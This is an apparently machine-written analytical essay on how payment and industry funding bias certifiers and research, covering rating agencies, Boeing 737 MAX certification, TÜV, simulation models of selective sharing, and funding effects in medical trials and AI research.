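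Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and divided the repayments into slices. Credit rating agencies usually gave a triple-A rating to the slices whose owners had first claim on the money, and these made up most of the pool. Some pension and money market funds could buy only top-rated debt, and banks that held it needed less capital. A triple-A rating was therefore worth money to both buyer and seller even if neither believed it. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* puts the agencies' revenue from issuers at nearly $5 billion in 2006.

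In January 2011 a majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created, called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* recounts that four members dissented and that a House committee later divided along party lines over the report. A Senate subcommittee reached a similar conclusion about the agencies after a two-year investigation. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, attributes inaccurate ratings partly to the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from investment banks, but also to bad models, inadequate resources and rules that created demand for top ratings.

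With so many causes, it is hard to tell how much the method of payment mattered. The agencies had charged issuers for more than 30 years before the crisis. Moody's employees told Congress that the company's culture had changed only after it went public, when managers encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share. People with no fees at stake also made mistakes. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), admitted to the inquiry that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed triple-A securities would remain easy to sell.

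S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 offers a better test. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. An economic boom would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it could not easily explain why S&P caught up.

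The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern is difficult to explain without the conflict of interest, although the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong. S&P might previously have been too strict, or might have received better information from issuers once they were its customers. The study does not show how much the same conflict added to the errors of 2006, when agencies were rating much more complicated securities.

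The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage securities in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The ratings were therefore informative, but they could still have been inflated, since the safest bonds would still have the highest ratings if an agency raised every rating by one step. A fund that may hold only triple-A debt needs the level to be right as well as the order, just as a smoker who buys a 1-milligram cigarette needs that figure to be accurate as well as the ranking of brands.

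Making investors pay for ratings would not necessarily fix this. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who want high returns but face capital rules on risky bonds also benefit from generous ratings. The Senate subcommittee's suggestion that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy looks more promising, because it would reward correct ratings whoever paid for them. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, allowed for changes of this kind but did little about the issuer-pays conflict.

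Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that used outside partnerships to hide debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen about as much for consulting and other services as for the audit. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2005. Few firms had more to lose, but Andersen's reputation belonged to the whole firm, while the partners in Houston depended on Enron for much of their income. The case counts against the common argument that certifiers stay honest to protect their reputation. Experiments on paid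 auditors can test the effect of payment more directly than one scandal can.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States. It has too few staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing these employees were called authorized representatives. They remained on Boeing's payroll but acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the agency's rules. Other countries' regulators delegate too, and the FAA had done so for more than 50 years. The current American programme, which dates from 2005, is meant to leave manufacturers with familiar, low-risk items so that the FAA can concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

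The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. By one count, the FAA office responsible for Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 authorized representatives.

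The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times until the pilots lost control. The same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

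The committee traced how MCAS had escaped close attention. In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. Boeing also knew that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, which the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

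In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it delete references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The authorized representatives knew the aircraft well. In 2015 one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. These problems later caused both crashes. But the representatives raised their concerns inside Boeing, and the rules did not require them to inform the FAA. The FAA therefore received their approvals but did not hear about their doubts. Fear may explain some of this silence. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per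 cent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing, overruling their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56 per cent of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought the agency was under too much outside influence and that this affected safety.

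The House committee calls this regulatory capture. The evidence that Boeing influenced the FAA is strong, but it is harder to say how much delegation contributed to the crashes. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model and would have wanted to save time and training costs under any system. FAA engineers might also have missed the flaw, since the agency's offices communicated badly about MCAS. Democratic staff wrote the report, but its delegation figures come from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, and much of the evidence about MCAS comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee accepts that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent, and concludes that the rules need to be fixed.

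### The failures that inquiries see

The FAA replied that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The claim has some support. Accidents on American airlines killed one passenger from 2010 to 2018, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. This record does not show that delegation is safe, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents, and it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Still, the MAX case alone would make crashes seem much more common than they have been.

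Inquiries are very good at establishing how a particular failure happened. The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from whistleblowers. Without that access, the public might never have learned about the 2013 decision not to present MCAS as new. But inquiries, like company archives, mostly cover cases that went wrong. The House committee investigated delegation only at Boeing, and the Senate subcommittee investigated Moody's and S&P but not Fitch, the third large rating agency. Jiang and colleagues had a better basis for measuring an average effect because they selected bonds by date of issue rather than because something had gone wrong.

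### Boiler owners who inspected each other

Some certifiers that industry created have earned public trust. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, about twenty boiler owners in the area founded a society to inspect their boilers. Factory owners elsewhere in Germany formed similar societies, and German states came to trust these inspectors enough to exempt the societies' members from government inspection. The societies developed into the *Technische Überwachungsvereine* (technical inspection associations), or TÜV, whose successors now inspect cars, lifts and many other products.

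The main difference is probably who suffered when an inspector made a mistake. The members used the boilers themselves and paid to learn the truth about them, because an explosion could destroy a member's factory and kill him or his workers. A cigarette maker lost nothing when a machine understated the tar, and a bank that had sold its mortgage bonds had passed much of the risk to somebody else. Boeing was somewhere in between, because the crashes cost it a great deal, but only years after it had saved money on certification and training.

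The societies' funding also helped. Inspectors were paid from many owners' contributions, so one angry member could not threaten their income the way Enron could threaten the income of Andersen's Houston partners. A member who left would have faced state inspectors instead, whereas a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. A society that became careless risked losing its members' exemption from state inspection.

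We cannot tell from one example which of these conditions mattered most. Boilers also became safer as steel and engineering improved, which would have improved any inspector's record. Boiler explosions were obvious, so inspectors learned of their mistakes quickly. Smokers, by contrast, took decades to develop cancer, and nobody could trace a particular tumour to a misleading tar reading.

TÜV companies have had serious failures when the company they inspected was paying them and most of the danger fell on other people. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and maintains that PIP deceived it. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared a mining company's dam at Brumadinho stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people, including workers and residents below it.

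## Mathematical models: how funding can shift a field without fraud

Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to study how industry influence affects research, which historians cannot test by rerunning the 1950s without the tobacco industry's money. They simulate a community of researchers, add a company, and check how often the community still finds the truth. The simulated researchers often reach the wrong conclusion even though they never cheat or take bribes.

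### Doctors who learn from each other

The economists Bala and Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, use a version in which doctors choose between an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one. The new treatment is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence in it. In every round, the doctors who think the new treatment is probably better give it to a fixed number of patients, while the others keep using the old one. They then tell their neighbours in the network what happened, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

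new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

A result that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other therefore doubles the odds.

The doctors can go wrong even when no company is involved. If a run of bad luck persuades all of them that the new treatment is worse, nobody tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. Zollman found that groups in which each doctor hears from only a few others avoid this more often, because bad results spread slowly and somebody usually keeps testing the treatment. However, these groups take longer to agree.

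### A company that never changes its mind

Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, added to the model a drug company that promotes its product whatever the evidence. Their example was DES, a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had found no benefit, and in the largest, DES increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s. Holman and Bruner blame the companies' advertisements and salesmen, and a free reference book whose entries came from the manufacturers, because they can find no other source of information that favoured the drug. This is an argument by elimination, and habit may explain some of the prescribing. But the companies knew from internal memos that leading doctors had rejected DES.

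In the simulation, the company tests only its own drug and reports success rates a few points too high. For example, the company's drug might work for 50 per cent of patients while the company reports 53, and a rival drug might work for 51. Even if every doctor correctly prefers the rival at first, only the company is testing its drug, so its inflated figures eventually persuade a doctor to try it. Her honest results show her and her neighbours that the drug is no better than the rival, so they return to the rival and stop testing the company's drug. The cycle then starts again, and the doctors never settle permanently on the truth.

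In this setting, hearing from more colleagues helps, which reverses Zollman's result. Six doctors who could all see each other's results used the better drug 63 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for six doctors in a sparser network, because more doctors in the sparser network had to repeat the work of debunking the company.

### Funding researchers whose methods already suit the company

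*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can shift a field without reporting false figures. The company can fund researchers whose existing methods tend to give results it welcomes, so that those methods spread. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection.

Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so doctors hoped to prevent heart attacks by suppressing it. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeat worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

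Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should assess these drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quicker measure became standard, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had by then killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

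Morganroth had recommended the same method before companies paid him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. This supports the claim that the money did not change anyone's opinion. However, besides selecting whom to fund, the companies chose who chaired an influential meeting, and other researchers could see what had happened to Winkle's funding.

The simulation leaves out such pressures. It has 20 researchers, and the right answer is not to give the drug, since 50 per cent of patients do well without it and 45 per cent with it. Each researcher's method makes the two options look somewhat better or worse than they are. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is, and the money lets that researcher run more trials. Now and then a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies someone's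 method. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.

In the model, company funding made researchers less likely to reach the right answer, and more funding reduced their chances further. Funding had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then could not select them by method.

Public funding did not necessarily help in Holman and Bruner's model. A public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers mostly gave extra money to those the company had already made productive. The agency did better when it judged productivity without counting industry-funded trials.

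Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that an agency would struggle to do this because researchers often disclose industry funding poorly. They also object that no real company knows in advance how often each researcher's method will favour it. This second objection matters less than it seems, since Morganroth's measurements were published in a journal where anyone could read them. In their own simulation, the company has to learn whom to fund from past results, and it still disrupts the consensus. A funder that gave out money at random counteracted the bias well, but a real agency would have to consider that random grants would also go to some bad researchers.

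A regulator can also limit the company's choice. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug approval rules restrain industry because they reduce the variety of methods. If the American regulator had insisted on counting deaths, the companies would have gained much less from funding the quicker measure. But such a rule gives companies a strong reason to influence the regulator instead, as they tried to with Morganroth's conference.

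### Eight honest studies that mislead

Weatherall and colleagues modelled policymakers who run no trials but hear from some of the researchers. A propagandist, based on the tobacco industry, sees every result and passes on only those that favour the worse treatment (selective sharing). Without the propagandist, the policymakers ended up only slightly behind the researchers. Under a wide range of settings with the propagandist, they became nearly certain that the worse treatment was better, while the researchers agreed on the truth.

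Suppose a new, safer treatment works for 60 per cent of patients. The maker of an older treatment wants people to believe that the new one works for only 40 per cent. Independent researchers run 50 honest studies with 10 patients each.

Even though the treatment works 60 per cent of the time, each study has about a 17 per cent chance of four or fewer successes, by the binomial formula. About eight of the 50 studies should therefore have such a result.

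A study with exactly four successes and six failures has a probability proportional to 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ if the rival hypothesis is true, and to 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶ if the treatment works 60 per cent of the time. The first number divided by the second is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 2.25, so each such study multiplies the odds of the false rival hypothesis by 2.25.

The manufacturer sends eight of the 50 studies to a policymaker, who sees no other evidence and does not consider how he chose them. She began 90 per cent confident of the truth, so she gave the falsehood odds of 1 to 9. Each study multiplies those odds by 2.25, so all eight multiply them by 2.25⁸, or about 657. The odds are now 73 to 1, which makes her about 99 per cent confident of the falsehood. If she had seen all 50 studies, with about 300 successes in 500 patients, she would have had practically no doubt of the truth.

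Larger studies would have protected her. With 100 patients per study, fewer than 2 per cent of studies have under 50 successes. If the researchers had split the same 500 patients into five studies, the manufacturer would have had about one chance in 12 of finding even one such study to send her. It might not have helped him much, because only the gap between failures and successes matters in this example. A study with 49 successes in 100 shifts her belief exactly as much as one with four in 10.

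Hearing from researchers directly would also help the policymaker. A typical study has six successes and multiplies the odds of the truth by 2.25, so eight studies picked at random would on average cancel the manufacturer's eight. But if researchers ran 500 small studies instead of 50, the manufacturer would have about 83 to send, and the policymaker would have to read many more of the researchers' studies to offset them. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, adding more researchers likewise often made policymakers' beliefs less accurate when each policymaker heard from a fixed number of researchers.

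### When sharing works better than producing

The company could also run its own studies, each as sound as anyone else's, and publish only the favourable ones. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production.

A company that publishes only results showing that a treatment failed benefits most from making each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each. If the treatment works 60 per cent of the time, about 400 patients will not recover, and the company can publish only those cases, making it look as if the treatment never works. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly support the treatment, so the company would have nothing to publish. Journals would reject a study of one patient, but they do publish small studies.

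Selective sharing tends to work better than biased production when many researchers are studying a hard question with small samples. Their studies will produce many misleading results by chance, and the company only has to publicise them. This costs less than research, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry work. Biased production makes more sense when few outsiders are working on the question. Under this strategy, extra independent researchers always hurt the company, because it doesn't use their results.

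Weatherall and colleagues found that when the difference between the treatments is tiny, somewhat larger samples can produce more misleading results, partly because very small studies often end in a tie, which a propagandist cannot use. To avoid this, a research funder would have to pay for studies large enough to detect the difference.

The length of the scientific debate also matters. On average, the researchers raise a policymaker's confidence in the truth each round, while the propagandist lowers it. If his effect is stronger, a long debate leaves policymakers further from the truth. If it is weaker, he can only delay their reaching it, which is probably closer to what the cigarette companies achieved. The slow debate that protected Zollman's researchers from hasty agreement can therefore harm the public. Michelini, Oso and colleagues found that it can also harm researchers, because when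 a company severely distorts the evidence, pursuing rival theories for a long time makes them more likely to settle on the wrong one.

A journalist can slow policymakers down without bad intentions. In another version of the simulation, a journalist reports one result for each side every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they saw all the evidence.

Industrial selection and selective sharing reinforce each other. When a company funds researchers whose results favour it, the literature contains more favourable results for the company to publicise. The publicity may also make those researchers more prominent. Their work can be sound, like Wilhelm Hueper's research linking asbestos to lung cancer, which the tobacco industry supported. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) analyse this kind of funding in *Industrial Distraction*.

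### What a more suspicious audience would do

The policymaker in the example is very naive, because she knows that the studies came from a company with something to sell but treats them as a random sample. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) makes a similar assumption about social networks, where people treat messages as evidence even though senders choose messages that fit their own opinions. That may be realistic for social media, but a health ministry with its own scientists should take into account how the studies were selected.

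The policymaker could do much better if she knew how many studies existed, which she could learn from a public register. If the rival hypothesis were true, about 32 of the 50 studies would have four or fewer successes. If she also knew that the manufacturer sent every study that suited him, she would notice that he had found only eight, and would become more confident of the truth.

She would gain nothing by trusting industry-funded studies less, because industry funded none of the 50. She would have to discount the studies because of who selected them. Discounting by funder also fails against industrial selection once researchers without industry funding have adopted the favoured method, and it can throw away good evidence. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* recommends that readers judge industry trials by their methods and results, and not rely on the authors'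 interpretation. A careful reader of the heart drug research might have asked why nobody was counting deaths, but reading eight sound studies carefully would not reveal the 42 that are missing.

The doctors in the DES simulation could not stop listening to the company, so Holman and Bruner ran a version in which doctors chose whom to trust. Each doctor gave more weight to colleagues whose results fit her beliefs and less to those whose results looked statistically surprising. With a large bias of 8 percentage points, doctors in the fixed network almost never used the better drug, but doctors who could choose whom to trust used it 80 per cent of the time. A large bias was easier to detect than a small one. Some doctors still trusted the company because it had already shaped their beliefs and its figures looked normal to them.

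Lead researchers who followed this rule in 1965 would have ignored Clair Patterson, whose accurate measurements clashed with what Robert Kehoe had taught them for decades. Weatherall and colleagues also warn that some sensible-looking ways of handling unreliable sources can split a community into lasting camps. Checking a surprising result costs money, but it is safer than no longer listening to the person who reported it.

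None of these simulations includes a rival company or campaign group with its own message. In the worked example, a rival who publicised every study with six or more successes would solve the problem completely, because the policymaker would then have all 50 studies except the ties, which carry no weight. A poorer rival who could publicise only eight studies with six successes each would cancel the manufacturer's eight and bring the policymaker back to 90 per cent. Opposing interests therefore help most when both sides can afford publicity, and the critics of leaded petrol could not afford it.

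The results also depend on the assumption that people update their beliefs about two options by a simple formula. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, used a less simplified model in which researchers exchange arguments. Industry influence still threatened their deliberation, both when industry steered research towards uninformative experiments and when it hid unwelcome private results. The danger is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the simpler model, but this work does not measure how large it is in any real field.

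### The same variables in AI evaluation

Most parts of these simulations have a counterpart in the testing of AI systems.

| In the simulations | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patients per study | Test questions and repeat runs behind each score |
| Difference between the two treatments | How far a system's behaviour is from the pass mark |
| Number of researchers | Number of groups testing the same system |
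| Researchers a policymaker hears directly | Evaluators whose full results a regulator or committee reads |
| A researcher's method | Choice of tasks, prompts and scoring rule |
| Extra trials paid for by a company | Grants, computing time and access to the system |
| Newcomers copying productive researchers | New evaluators adopting the best-known tests |
| The propagandist | A developer or trade body that publicises only flattering scores |

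A developer could easily defend the CV ranker from the first section by selective sharing if many laboratories each tested it on a handful of CVs. It could use industrial selection by giving free access to laboratories that make only trivial edits, and none to those that test whether the ranker treats older applicants fairly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) also warns that companies can fund research that shifts the blame for a product's effects from its design to its users. The CV ranker's developer, for example, might fund honest studies of how recruiters misuse rankings.

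Adding a test run to an AI evaluation costs far less than adding a patient to a medical trial, so evaluators have less excuse for small samples. But the low cost also lets a developer run many tests privately and publish the best results. Developers also update their AI systems often, which can force evaluators to start collecting evidence again, whereas the treatment in the simulations never changes.

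## Statistical comparisons of industry-funded and other research

To measure how much industry funding changes results, researchers collect many studies of similar questions, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group favours the sponsor's product. They have done this most thoroughly in medicine, where most trial reports name their funder and trials of similar drugs are easy to compare. In AI, researchers have mostly counted ties between scientists and companies, which can identify people who might be biased but can't establish whether they are.

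### Drug and device trials

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the main comparison, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, in 2017. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

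The review reports its findings as risk ratios, which divide the share of company-sponsored studies with a favourable result by the same share among other studies. The ratio for efficacy, meaning whether the product worked, was 1.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 company trials would too. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (interval 1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

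The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers had examined this, but the finding suggests that some of the slant comes from how authors describe their data.

The review had much weaker evidence on side effects. Company trials reported reassuring safety results 1.37 times as often as other trials, but this estimate came from four papers. Its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so company trials might report such results almost three times as often as other trials, or about a third less often. TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for openness in medical research, nonetheless summarised the review as showing that company trials routinely report less harm.

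On standard quality checks, company-sponsored and independent trials did about equally well at assigning patients randomly, concealing the next assignment from doctors, keeping track of patients and reporting the outcomes they had promised to report. The company trials did better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Readers who judge a trial only by its methods, as some experts advise, could therefore check everything on the usual list and still miss whatever makes the results of company trials more favourable.

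Sismondo, who co-wrote an earlier edition of the review, argues that the difference must be bias, because independent funding has no reason to push results in any consistent direction. But a company that is good at choosing drugs would produce the same difference even if its trials were completely fair. Companies test drugs on small groups first and abandon many that fail, so the drugs they pay to test in large trials may be better than average.

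Results from trials comparing rival drugs are harder to explain this way, because a company's rivals have also chosen their drugs carefully. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a review of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, included six studies supported by drug companies. Five reported differences favouring the supporter's drug, and the sixth found the drugs equally effective. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but luck in choosing drugs is not a very convincing explanation for all five results.

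Studies do not always find a funding effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* cites 11 studies of surgical research. Five found that industry sponsorship was associated with positive results, and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. Surgical research may be less prone to the effect, or the studies may have been too small to detect it.

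### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero found a far larger difference in 1998, in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 such articles, 39 of which concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39.

BMJ's news report on their work, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, adds that these 29 made up 94 per cent of the reviews by authors with such ties. There must therefore have been 31 reviews by tobacco-affiliated authors, and we can calculate the remaining figures from that total.

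| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds of concluding that passive smoking is harmless were 29 to 2 for authors affiliated with the tobacco industry and 10 to 65 for other authors, an odds ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero reported a ratio of 88.4 after adjusting for the article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. None of these factors was associated with the conclusion once they had accounted for the author's ties.

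Affiliated authors called passive smoking harmless 94 per cent of the time and other authors about 13 per cent, so affiliated authors were roughly seven times as likely to do so, even though the odds ratio is 88. The odds ratio is imprecise, with an interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two affiliated reviews reached the opposite conclusion, but even the lower bound is a very strong association.

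The tobacco companies had good reason to recruit consultants who already doubted that second-hand smoke was dangerous, so the comparison does not show that funding changed anyone's views. The effect on readers was much the same either way. Across all 106 reviews, 37 per cent found no harm, which suggests that experts were divided. Excluding the reviews by industry-affiliated authors lowers the figure to 13 per cent. Most readers could not make that correction themselves because, as the BMJ report notes, three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding sources.

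A smaller study, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, found a similar pattern for artificially sweetened drinks. Three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had results that favoured the drinks, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. Poor methods do not explain the gap, because 20 of those 23 reviews also had a high risk of bias. But there were only four industry-sponsored reviews, so a different result in one of them would have changed the comparison considerably.

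### Where the difference comes from

A company that wants a trial to make its new painkiller look good, without breaking any rule, can start by choosing an easier question to test. It is much easier to show that a drug works better than a placebo than to show that it works better than the best painkiller already on sale.

If the company does compare its drug with a rival, it can choose the rival's dose. A low dose makes the rival look less effective, and a high dose causes more side effects, which makes the new drug look easier to tolerate. Checking whether the company assigned patients at random would not reveal either choice.

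The company must then decide what to measure and for how long. A painkiller that damages the heart after a year of use may look safe in a six-week trial. Sismondo cites Merck, which used most of the available techniques across its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, including careful choices of comparison drug, dose, patients and duration.

Finally, the company can decide which trials to publish. Antidepressant trials with positive results were much more likely to be published than those with negative results, and companies sometimes published the positive trials several times in different combinations. Researchers discovered this because drug regulators had also received the unpublished trials. Checking the quality of published trials cannot reveal that others were withheld.

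Reviewers using standard checks mostly assess whether a trial answered its question fairly, not whether the company chose a question whose answer was bound to favor it. That probably explains much of why Lundh and colleagues could measure a funding effect but could not trace it to the usual faults.

Sismondo adds that "funding" is a misleading word for what drug companies do. About 70 to 75 per cent of their spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent scientists as grants. Companies or their contractors usually design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article, even when the named authors work at universities. The funding effect in medicine therefore mostly reflects what happens when a company runs the research. A grant to a professor who designs her own study might have a much smaller effect, so the ratio of 1.27 is not a reliable estimate for university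 research on AI.

The most cited recent trials give this some support. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The share of favourable results was almost identical for trials with and without an author from industry. It differed between trials analysed only by company statisticians and the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

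### Company ties among AI researchers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known study of industry money in AI research, looked for ties between 14 large technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58 per cent) had received one. Thirty-two of these 33 had a tie when the study also counted support during graduate study and past employment, including internships.

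These percentages leave out many people whose websites gave too little information. Funding was unknown for 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the true share with direct company funding could be anywhere between 39 and 71 per cent. The paper describes a majority of AI ethics faculty as "looking to Big Tech for money", but its figures would count a professor who won one award ten years earlier and never sought another.

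In the paper's tables, 48 of the 83 professors working on AI of any kind (58 per cent) had received company money, the same percentage as among those who wrote about AI ethics. At these universities, company funding therefore looks more like general support for the field than an attempt to win over its critics. The ties could still matter more for the ethics researchers, since they judge products that their funders sell.

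Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, two journals that policymakers read. Ten of the 17 had at least one author with a past or present tie to a large technology company. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked for a large technology company or had recently done so. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

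Later studies have covered far more papers in less detail. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, identifying funders from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The data end that year, before governments began to rely on outside tests of chatbots. They also leave out NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

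From 2018 to 2022 the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. These medians are better evidence than the study's headline figure of 12 per cent of industry-funded papers achieving a high citation impact, against 4 and 2 per cent in the other groups. Those percentages are misleading because each is the group's h5-index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers have at least *n* citations each, divided by the number of papers in the group. The index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so a larger group tends to get a lower percentage even if its papers are just as good. There were 4,801 industry-funded papers and 25,190 with other funding.

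The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity", because industry-funded papers cited each other about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. But papers in the other two groups favoured their own group even more, so industry-funded papers were the least insular of the three on this measure.

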